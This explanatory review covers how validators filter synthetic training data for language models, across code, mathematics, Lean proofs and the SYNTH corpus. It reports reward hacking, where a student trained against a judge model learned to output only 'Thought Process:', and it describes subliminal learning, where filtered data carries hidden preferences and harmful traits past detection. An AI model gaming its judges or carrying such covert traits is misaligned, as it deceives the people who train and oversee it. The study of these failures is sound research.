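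These subjects favour SYNTH, because the models trained on it learned from the same articles the test is based on. A second test used 600 well-developed Wikipedia articles from outside the seed collection, matched to the first set in popularity and in the share of articles about people. Pleias compared its mixture-of-experts model with OLMoE, a web-trained one that also uses about a billion parameters at a time.

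| | SYNTH model, seed subjects | SYNTH model, new subjects | OLMoE, seed subjects | OLMoE, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer (%) | 20 | 67 | 1 | 7 |
| Precision when it answered (%) | 82 | 62 | 83 | 81 |

The SYNTH model often declined to answer when it lacked the facts, as the refusal examples were meant to teach, but its refusals were unreliable. It declined to answer on about a fifth of the subjects it was trained on and attempted a third of the new ones. Its precision (the share of checkable claims that were right) was 62% on the new subjects it attempted, and fell to 55% on subjects whose titles never occur in the SYNTH text.

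OLMoE's attempted answers about the 600 new subjects contained 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones. The more cautious SYNTH model's answers contained 960 and 596, so OLMoE made about eleven times as many supported claims but only about four times as many contradicted ones. OLMoE had trained on roughly a hundred times as many tokens, which probably covered many of these subjects. No validator could have supplied the facts missing from SYNTH's seeds, just as none could supply the operations missing from a CAD script.

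The confidence symbols carried some information. When the mixture of experts used mostly "uncertain" symbols in its reasoning, the article supported 41% of its claims, compared with 50% when it used mostly "confident" ones. In the 56-million-parameter model the figure was 17% either way, though that model made slightly fewer claims when it used mostly "uncertain" symbols.

### Adding a specialism to a SYNTH model

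If seed texts limit what a student model knows, adding new ones should extend its knowledge. Pleias tested this on telecommunications with about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia and 90 million from the technical standards for mobile networks. The pipeline turned these into 460 million synthetic tokens, and the team fine-tuned the 594-million-parameter model on them. The model's accuracy on TeleQnA, a telecoms test, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. On questions about the standards, the share of its claims that the documents supported rose from 21.5% to 38.8%.

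A language-model judge scored the original model 27.8 out of 100 on 50 telecoms questions. A version fine-tuned with only the Wikipedia seeds scored 58.7, and the version with the standards scored 67.8. The choice of seeds clearly mattered, but the experiment does not show that rewriting the seeds was necessary, because *It's All Training* reports no model fine-tuned directly on the original standards.

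The team also taught the models tool calling, which means writing a structured request to another program, such as a weather service. One model invented the tools, the user's question and the correct call, and another wrote the reasoning. The team produced 532,000 examples this way from 28,428 seed passages. After further training on a mix of these examples and ordinary SYNTH data, the 594-million-parameter model scored 53.1% on a public tool-calling benchmark. Google's FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model specialized for tool calling, scored 49.2%. Pleias's 321-million-parameter model, which is closer in size to FunctionGemma, scored 47.7%.

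Before this training, the larger Pleias model never called a tool but still scored 28.0%, because the right response to some of the questions is not to call one. A program can easily check the format of a tool call. When the tools are imaginary, it is harder to check whether the call is right for the user's request, so the quality of these labels depends on the model that wrote them.

### Synthetic text with and without web text

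SYNTH's students were trained without web text, so their results don't show what adding some would do. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Hugging Face varied the mix of web and synthetic text. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter students from scratch on 21 billion tokens each. The generator was usually the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, slightly smaller than the students. It rewrote web pages as mathematics problems, FAQs, tables or tutorials. No validator checked the rewritten pages for accuracy.

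The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks, and higher is better. The student models in the last column trained on half synthetic and half web text.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

A student trained on DCLM, the best web corpus in the study, scored 13.77. Only the mathematics problems reached that score on their own. Mixing helped every format, although the gain for mathematics was smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs.

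DCLM is a demanding comparison, however, because the generator rewrote pages from a different dataset, FineWeb-HQ, which contains web pages with high scores for educational value. A student trained on the original FineWeb-HQ pages scored 11.82, lower than all four students trained only on synthetic text. Rewriting the pages therefore made them better training data for these tests, even when the mixture contained no human text.

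The synthetic-only students were weak on common sense about everyday situations. On HellaSwag, they scored between 6.05 and 6.99, compared with 9.25 for DCLM. (These scores use a different scale from the phi-1.5 percentages.) Niklaus and colleagues attribute the loss to generated text being less varied than the web. Their detailed results suggest that the source pages also contributed. Training on the original FineWeb-HQ pages gave a score of only 7.51, while training on pages with low educational scores gave 8.95. More than half of the gap to DCLM therefore existed before any text was generated, probably because selecting educational pages had removed much of the everyday material. Adding web text raised the students' scores only to about the level of the source pages.

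A small amount of web text may be enough. In a later series with a better generator, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the average score rose from 15.1 with 10% synthetic text to 16.8 with 60%, and was still 16.7 with 90%. Kang and colleagues recommend 30%, but the difference may come from the tests. They scored students on predicting human text, which web pages train directly, whereas the Hugging Face benchmarks consist mostly of questions, which the rewritten pages also contain. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing better data with data that resemble the test. The series stops at 90% synthetic text, so it doesn't show how much the last 10% of web text helps with this generator.

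The two studies largely agree that a larger generator helps only up to a point. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter version was no better and sometimes worse. The useful size was even smaller in the Hugging Face study. With mathematics problems, students scored 13.80 when the generator had 270 million parameters, 15.31 with 1 billion and 14.76 with 27 billion. Rewriting a page already in the prompt takes much less knowledge than writing a textbook chapter from memory.

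Hugging Face used these results to build FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion tokens written by SmolLM2. Generating it took about 14,700 GPU-hours, whereas Cosmopedia took over 10,000 for 25 billion tokens. The best version, tables mixed with web text, scored 17.18. In 72 runs with students of up to 6.2 billion parameters, adding tables to FineWeb-HQ raised the average score by around 5 points, well above the typical difference of less than half a point between repeated runs.

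### Template collapse

SmolLM2's win was surprising because it followed instructions poorly. When asked to turn a page into a mathematics problem, Qwen3 reliably produced one, such as how many times a disc turns in five minutes at 120 revolutions per minute. SmolLM2 responded to one page with a list of heart monitors and no calculation.

Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs for the mathematics prompt from each of six generators. They found what they call "template collapse" in Qwen3, where a generator follows one pattern so consistently that its outputs become repetitive. Of its 10,000 outputs, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, essentially the heading "Problem:".

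| Generator | Student's score | Different openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Correct equations (%) | Outputs without any digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 57.3 | 23.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 3,733 | 71.1 | 2.1 |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 61.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 68.1 | 7.7 |
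| Qwen3 | 14.49 | 40 | 7,619 | 78.9 | 0.1 |

The student's score in this table is an average over all four formats, while the other columns cover only mathematics problems.

The top and bottom rows fit the theory that variety matters more than following instructions or even correctness, but the four generators in between don't. SmolLM2 has the largest number of different openings, the worst arithmetic and the best student, while Qwen3 has the fewest openings, the best arithmetic and the worst student. Falcon 3, however, has fewer than a third as many openings as Gemma 3 or Granite 3.1, and its student did better than either of theirs. The first ten characters are also a crude measure of variety, since two problems can share a heading and nothing else. Using a broader measure, Niklaus and colleagues found a real but weak correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and the student's performance.

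They also suggest a simpler explanation, that SmolLM2 succeeded because its own training included explicit rewriting exercises. Its students were strongest in reading comprehension, where the ability to restate a passage faithfully would help most. Arithmetic errors probably did little damage because only one of the 12 benchmarks tests school mathematics, and all the students did about equally badly on it.

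A validator that required a proper mathematics problem would have accepted nearly everything from the generator whose student performed worst and rejected at least 23% of the output from the generator whose student performed best. This does not show that such a filter would do harm, because Niklaus and colleagues did not train a student on only the SmolLM2 outputs that pass the check.

### Two rankings of SYNTH

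Niklaus and colleagues also trained their standard student on existing corpora. When trained on SYNTH, it scored 10.03, slightly below its score on Cosmopedia (10.33) and far below its score on DCLM (13.77). Of the eight corpora in that comparison, only the web pages with low educational scores did worse than SYNTH. Yet Pleias found that SYNTH beat human-written text by 16 points on multiple-choice tests, in an experiment that differed from this one in almost every respect.

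| | Pleias | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Student's parameters | 594 million | 1.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 158 billion | 21 billion |
| Passes through SYNTH | about two | about a quarter of one |
| Test format | chat question with no examples, reasoning allowed | text to complete, after three solved examples |
| Human-written text | Wikipedia, educational PDFs | DCLM and three other web corpora |
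| SYNTH's average score | 42.2 (multiple choice) | 10.03 |
| Best score with human-written text | 26.1 (multiple choice) | 13.77 |

The test formats probably matter a great deal, because each test favours the corpus that resembles it. SYNTH consists of questions followed by reasoning and an answer, and the Pleias test uses the same format. In the Hugging Face test, the model simply continues a text. A web-trained model does this throughout its training, but the task is unfamiliar to a model trained on SYNTH.

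The training budgets also differ by a factor of more than seven. At 21 billion tokens, the student had trained on only a fraction of SYNTH, and a corpus that repeats each fact in many forms may need more training before it shows a benefit. Pleias reports that its 594-million-parameter model was still improving when training stopped at 158 billion tokens. We don't know whether a model trained on DCLM would improve as much with the same additional training.

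The Hugging Face result shows that SYNTH is a poor substitute for good web text when training a text-completion model on a small budget, but it cannot show how good a chat model SYNTH produces. Pleias used SYNTH to train a working question-answering model in a single stage. That model scored higher than models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs and then briefly trained further. Pleias did not test the best web text, so its result does not show that SYNTH beats it.

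The studies agree that models trained on synthetic text lag on benchmarks that reward broad web knowledge. In the Hugging Face tests, the SYNTH student scored about half as high as the DCLM student on HellaSwag (4.71 against 9.25) and less than half as high on a trivia test (6.07 against 13.76). *It's All Training* reports that its models fall well behind Qwen3-0.6B on such benchmarks and attributes this to the limited set of seeds.

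A fairer comparison would train identical student models on SYNTH and DCLM for 158 billion tokens each, give the DCLM model a comparable amount of training on questions and reasoning, and test both models in both formats. Measuring the effect of validation would also require a third model, trained on SYNTH with the rejected examples put back.

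## How validators work and what they miss

A validator checks one specific property of a candidate, and acceptance guarantees only that property. For example, a CAD program can produce a valid solid that is the wrong part. The table lists the main types of validator, roughly from the weakest guarantee to the strongest, except for the last two, agreement and a model as judge, which provide evidence that an answer is right but guarantee nothing.

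| Validator | What goes in | What acceptance means | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The candidate's text | It follows the required format | The content |
| Execution | A program | It runs without an error | The result |
| Geometric or physical check | A shape or simulated object | It meets the listed conditions | Whether it is the object requested |
| Unit tests | A program, with inputs and expected outputs | It gives the right output on those inputs | Other inputs, and often speed |
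| Answer key | A final answer and the known answer | The two match | The reasoning, or the key |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | The proof establishes the statement | Whether the statement matches the problem |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to one question | This answer is the most common | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |
| Model as judge | A question and an answer | Another model calls the answer correct | Anything the judge misses |

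A validator that checks only whether data parses can accept invalid content. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) had language models continue chess openings. Their filter checked that the moves were in proper chess notation, but not that they were legal. The model they tried in early checks rarely wrote a fully legal continuation, so much of the accepted data probably contained illegal moves.

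Running a program also catches crashes, but not incorrect output. In the string-editing task, a program that returns "Zoe" instead of "L" still runs, and a game that launches may be unplayable. Geometric checks examine the result, but only for conditions their designers specified. CAD-Recode's validator, for example, did not require the shape to be one connected part.

For mathematics problems with known answers, a program usually compares the final answer with a key. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of validator errors and found that these programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On mathematics their precision is at least 99% and their average recall is 86% to 93%, but on general science questions recall falls to between 35% and 58%. Results also depend on settings, as four configurations of widely used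 checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the key. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a program can check. The checker, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so barring bugs, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. But a person or a model first has to translate the problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check the translation.

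*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The Lean translation leaves out the 4 and asks only for a number that divides 12. Lean then accepts a proof that the answer is 3 and a proof that it is 6.

If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation into Lean must be wrong. Researchers used this to test statements from three openly available translation models. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and 5.4% of all statements failed the test, or nearly 12% of those with a proof. The true share of bad translations is probably higher, because the test misses those where the only provable answer is wrong. Among statements with a proof, the hardest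 competition problems had the highest failure rate.

Errors like these also occur in established collections of Lean problems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections, some in several versions, and found 4,833 possible defects. They proved 398 of these, including statements that had a counterexample and statements whose assumptions were contradictory, so that anything followed from them. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), the formal and informal versions disagree for more than half of the problems in miniF2F, one of the five collections.

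A translation can also hide a mistake in the original. A model may turn a false claim into a true formal statement, and the proof then seems to confirm the false claim. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". Even a faithful statement may accept a useless answer. Lin and colleagues point out that if the problem is to find all real x such that x² = 4, Lean accepts "the set of all x such that x² = 4" as an answer.

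A second validator can check the translation, but it also makes errors. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a method that compares what follows from the formal statement with what should follow from the original. On the paper's own benchmark, the method caught 89.6% of the bad translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the bad translations, and checking only that the statement was well formed caught 41.2%.

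The harm from a bad translation depends on what the student has to learn. A student that only writes Lean proofs can still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement, unless contradictory assumptions make the proof trivial. For a student that answers questions in English, the candy problem with the answer 6 is a false positive.

### Agreement and model judges

Without an answer key, a developer can sample several answers from a model and keep those that match the most common one. This works if the model's mistakes are scattered. If the model tends to repeat the same mistake, the most common answer can be wrong, and the filter then keeps only wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on 73% of the harder AIME 2024 problems.

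A judge model reads the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Judges can score essays and explanations that no fixed rule can, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. Some judges approve an answer consisting only of a colon. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's average false-positive rate to 80.6%.

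A student can learn to exploit such a weakness. In one reinforcement-learning run with a judge of this kind, 94% of the outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based validators were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives can stall or ruin learning if the student can learn to trigger them. Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning favours the same outputs, but it updates the student only once per round, so the damage would probably build up more slowly.

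### Precision after filtering

The quality of filtered data depends on the generator as well as the validator. Let p be the share of candidates that are good, T the share of good candidates that the validator accepts (its recall), and F the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Out of N candidates, it accepts pTN good ones and (1 − p)FN bad ones. Precision is the good share of everything accepted, and N cancels:

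precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The same validator yields a larger share of bad data on harder problems, where fewer candidates are good. Suppose it accepts 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If 20% of 1,000 candidates are good, it accepts 190 good ones and 80 bad ones, so 70% of the accepted data is good. On harder problems, where only 2% are good, it accepts 19 good ones and 98 bad ones, and the good share falls to 16%.

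Accepting every good candidate would raise that 16% only to 17%, because nearly all the contamination comes from F. To reach 95% precision at p = 0.02, F would have to fall to about 0.001, meaning the validator accepts only one in every thousand bad candidates.

T and F also change with the problems and the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges accepted fewer of the correct answers when problems were harder, and more of the wrong answers when these came from stronger models, probably because a strong model's mistakes look more plausible.

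Gupta and Joshi report that one validator, which had no answer key, rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. As the generator improved, the share of wrong answers that the validator accepted rose from 32% to 83%. If a validator accepts 83% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones, a set of answers that is half right before filtering is only 53% right afterwards.

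### What better tests change

Good unit tests are hard to write. Suppose a program has to add up the distances from every node in a tree to its root. A method that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, because they are shallow, but takes far too long when the tree is one long chain. Random tests almost never include such a chain, so the slow program passes.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such cases. For each competition problem, GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly. It also writes programs that generate larger random inputs, with a separate program for each category when answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no". Finally, it describes plausible but flawed solutions and writes programs that generate inputs to break them. Another generated program discards invalid inputs. The expected outputs come from up to eight correct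 solutions written by people, and the method keeps a set of tests only if two of those solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The method therefore still needs human-written problems and solutions.

The precision and recall figures are for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and come from comparing the tests' verdicts with official competition results on 1,253 problems. TACO and CodeContests are earlier collections of problems with tests.

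| Tests | Precision, easiest problems (%) | Precision, hardest problems (%) | Average precision (%) | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96.4 | 17.8 | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| CodeContests | 92.6 | 10.8 | 51.6 | 86.0 |
| HARDTESTGEN, directly written inputs only | 88.3 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 92.3 |
| HARDTESTGEN, all inputs | 95.2 | 55.9 | 79.2 | 91.7 |

Precision drops sharply on hard problems with every set of tests, as the formula predicts. The program-generated inputs nearly double average precision and lower recall by less than one point. Precision also improves when a better model writes the candidate programs. With GPT-4o, the full tests reach 82.4% precision on the hardest problems, which suggests that the larger share of correct candidates outweighs any increase in plausible mistakes.

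He and colleagues then used the tests to train Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model. They sampled five solutions to each problem and chose 4,989 problems with at least one passing and one failing solution. They built three training sets from these problems, each with one solution per problem, and tested the resulting models on 105 other problems.

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
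|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Failed the tests | 34.0 | 54.9 |
| Chosen at random | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Passed the tests | 36.0 | 60.0 |

Even the accepted solutions lowered pass@1, though they raised pass@10. The random set also gave a lower pass@1 than the set of failures, even though it contained some correct programs. The test had only 105 problems, so one percentage point is about one problem and small differences mean little.

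This experiment compares accepted with rejected solutions, not good tests with poor ones. The team's reinforcement-learning experiment compares the tests, using the same roughly 5,000 problems and training setup for both. The model reached 37.0% at pass@1 and 57.1% at pass@10 with TACO's tests, and 39.4% and 64.8% with HARDTESTGEN's. The better tests improved both scores, with the larger gain at pass@10.

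### Programs that pass without solving the problem

Tests for large software projects have further gaps. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, uses the developers' own tests as its validator. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a bug fix in Django, a framework for building websites, that changes how text is escaped (made safe to display on a web page). The tests check the escaped text but not the code that later processes web addresses in it, so a slightly altered fix that changes the program's behaviour passes every test.

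According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), wrong fixes can pass because the tests either never run the affected code or run it but check its behaviour too superficially. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two estimates of how often this happens. In a review of 251 fixes from one system, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Across three other systems, an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong.

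Tests can be much more reliable when they are designed to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 programs that passed its competition-derived tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to the competition site's official judge. The judge rejected only four, or 1.85%.

Tests written by models are much weaker. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required a set of tests to fail on the original bug, accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones, across 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate fixes. The best system's tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix in 59.3% of tasks, but met all three requirements in only 9.2%. Without human review, such tests will let wrong programs into the training data and keep some correct ones out.

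### Right answers from wrong steps

A validator that only compares final answers with an answer key does not check the reasoning. A solution may contain the error 9 × 5 = 50 and still end with the correct answer of 45, and a student model trained on it also learns the error.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested whether removing such solutions helps. Zhang put Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a pretrained model, through five rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on 7,473 school mathematics questions written by people, with known answers. The model wrote eight solutions per problem in each round, and Zhang compared several ways of filtering them.

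The strictest filter required a correct answer and added three checks on the steps. The first used a program to recalculate the arithmetic it could read and required at least 80% of it to be right. The second looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and the third for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. Accuracy was measured on separate test questions, where the original model scored 80.5%. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's solutions to the same problem overlap in wording, so a higher score means more repetition.

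| Solutions kept | Number kept, round 1 | Accuracy after rounds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (%) | Self-BLEU after rounds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 7,473 | 82.1, 81.2, 78.1, 75.4, 73.2 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.47, 0.56, 0.64 |
| Most common answer | 47,561 | 84.0, 85.8, 86.1, 85.7, 85.1 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 |
| Correct answer | 46,836 | 84.8, 86.2, 86.6, 86.3, 85.8 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.37, 0.39, 0.41 |
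| Correct answer and checked steps | 30,983 | 84.2, 86.7, 88.2, 89.5, 91.0 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.35 |

The step checks removed about a third of the solutions with correct answers, yet the student trained on the remaining solutions improved in every round. Its score on MATH-500, which was not used for training, rose from 45.5% to 51.2%, while a student trained on solutions filtered only by answer reached 46.2%. The comparison with the student trained on unfiltered solutions is less fair because that student had far fewer solutions to train on.

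It is less certain that the improvement came from removing bad reasoning, because the checks were loose. A solution with one wrong calculation out of five could still pass. About 22% of the first-round solutions with correct answers contained no arithmetic the program could read, so they passed the arithmetic check automatically.

The pass rates also suggest that the checks may have rejected some solutions because of their wording. Among solutions with correct answers, 84.1% passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% the consistency check and 91.8% the check for impossible values. If failures on the three checks were unrelated, 67.3% would pass all three, and 66.3% did. If careless reasoning caused the failures, the same solutions would probably fail several checks, and more would pass all three. However, Zhang's audit of 100 rejected solutions put false rejections at no more than 3.5%. The result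 also comes from a single model, on problems where simple arithmetic is a large part of the reasoning.

### Traits passed on through filtered data

Accepted data can also carry information about the model that wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student started as the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was harmful behaviour.

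Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment with openly available models. They found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. They also tested preferences for politicians. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour him. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers.

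Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended heavily on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

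Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different initial weights, and their theory assumed shared initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

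The effect was still much larger when the teacher and student shared an origin. When both started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the models differed in both initial weights and training data order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also required so much fine-tuning that the student became worse at ordinary language.

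A validator that examines one list at a time has little chance of catching a teacher's bias. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. The data still contains information about the bias, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's hidden instruction from such data, even in cases where the student had hardly changed.

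Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears across the dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched their frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the effect, so their order seems to matter more in those models.

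The risk is greatest when the teacher is a specially instructed or fine-tuned copy of the student's own starting model. A script has no preferences to pass on. The risk is less certain for the SYNTH students, which trained from scratch on text from Gemma models. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia models on a teacher's word probabilities and found that they acquired almost no preference in the first 2,000 of their 143,000 pretraining steps. But a student trained from scratch keeps learning from its teacher's text long after that stage.

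## What a strict filter costs and what it buys

A developer can make a validator stricter by adding tests or by requiring programs to pass all of them instead of most. A stricter validator lets fewer bad programs into the training data, but it usually rejects more good ones too. Two studies of code generation give nearly opposite advice about this trade-off. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) concludes that common practice is too rigid and throws away useful programs. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the correct candidates can be left out of a training set with almost no effect, while wrong programs do measurable harm.

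Neither study trains a student only on synthetic data. Gureja and colleagues fine-tune Cohere's pretrained Command 7B model on 70,000 synthetic programs, 70,000 examples from public collections of competition code, and a small share (5%) of other tasks. Zhou and colleagues start from pretrained Qwen3 models and keep a fixed set of reference solutions in the training data. Both studies vary only the filter on the synthetic data, and the fixed data probably reduce the harm from a bad filter. For example, if the filter removes hard problems, Command 7B still sees hard problems in the competition code. A student trained only on accepted examples would have no other source for what the filter removed, so the direction of these results should carry over to such training better than their size.

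### More tests, fewer hard problems

In the study by Gureja and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 normally wrote the problems, solutions and tests. The team trained three student models per condition and averaged their pass@1 over six benchmarks.

The first experiments varied the quality of the tests. For "minimal" tests, the model writing them was given only the problem. For "structured" tests, it was also given a solution and the existing tests, and had to target edge cases. For "contrastive" tests, it was given several candidate solutions and had to write tests that some of them would fail. Each training set contained 70,000 programs that had passed all their tests. Structured tests raised the student's score by about 3 points over minimal ones, and contrastive tests added another point. Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised the score by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java,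 but didn't help in Python or JavaScript.

Adding more tests of the same quality was less useful. Students trained on programs that had passed two tests scored 3 points higher than those trained on programs that had passed one, but requiring three or four tests lowered the score again. The extra tests mostly removed hard problems, according to a second model's difficulty ratings.

To test whether the hard problems mattered, the team changed the mix. One training set contained 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had these shares reversed. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher, although the programs in that set had to pass only 60% of their tests. That is twice the gain from replacing minimal tests with structured ones.

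Gureja and colleagues then varied the share of tests a program had to pass, from 10% to 100%. In most programming languages, thresholds of 60% to 80% gave the best results. The benefit depended on the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by 1 point with structured tests but reduced it by half a point with minimal tests. These differences are weak evidence because they are small and rest on only three runs.

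A made-up example shows how such a pattern could arise. Suppose each problem has four tests, some of them faulty. A correct program passes each test with a probability of 90% on an ordinary problem and 70% on a hard one, where the model that writes the tests makes more mistakes. A wrong program passes each weak test half the time and each rich test 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, these are the chances of acceptance:

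| Candidate | Must pass all four tests (%) | Must pass at least three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program, ordinary problem | 66 | 95 |
| Correct program, hard problem | 24 | 65 |
| Wrong program, weak tests | 6 | 31 |
| Wrong program, rich tests | 0.2 | 3 |

With a single test, the validator would accept 90% of the correct programs for ordinary problems and 70% of those for hard ones. Requiring four passes lowers these rates to 66% and 24%, and the wider gap makes hard problems rarer in the training data. Allowing one failure recovers most of the hard problems. It also lets in almost a third of the wrong programs if the tests are weak, but only about 3% if they are rich.

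### How many rejected programs were good

Gureja and colleagues also had human programmers review the minimal tests for 300 Python programs, 200 that had passed and 100 that had failed. The reviewers rated only 21% of the tests both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but missing some cases. When junior experts wrote further tests, 49% of the rejected programs passed them.

That 49% mostly reflects how bad the minimal tests were, rather than how strict the filter was. Their verdicts agreed with those of the expert tests little more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If that figure and the 49% refer to the same expert tests, about 57% of the accepted programs passed them, hardly more than the rejected ones. In that case, the filter discarded about 30% of the good programs in the sample and raised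 the share of good ones only from 54% to 57%.

Correctness still mattered. For each of 41,000 problems, the team found one program that passed the tests and one that failed them. Students trained on the passing programs scored 3 points higher than students trained on the failing ones. Difficulty cannot explain the difference, because the problems were identical. Even here, "passing" was not strict, as the passing programs passed 85% of their tests on average, compared with 5% for the failing ones.

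In another comparison, student models trained on synthetic solutions came within 1 point of those trained on human-written solutions to the same problems. This is encouraging for training only on synthetic data, at least for the solutions.

### What a strict launch check bought

Zhou and colleagues worked with video games built in Godot, a free game engine. The student has to write a complete project, including its settings, scenes and scripts, from a one-paragraph description. A single script the engine can't read, or a single reference to a missing file, can stop the whole game from running.

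The strict check starts the project without a display and requires the engine to exit normally, with no errors in reading scripts or loading files. The lenient check only opens and closes the project, which can succeed even when the scripts are broken. Of 888 candidates from the initial student model, the lenient check accepted 887 and the strict check accepted 73.

The initial student was Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on 111 reference projects. In each round, the current student wrote eight candidates for each training task. The team kept up to two different accepted projects per task, added them to the reference projects and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set. They tested each student on 25 tasks from four genres absent from training (horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games).

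| Projects added to the 111 reference projects | Test candidates that launched cleanly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6 |
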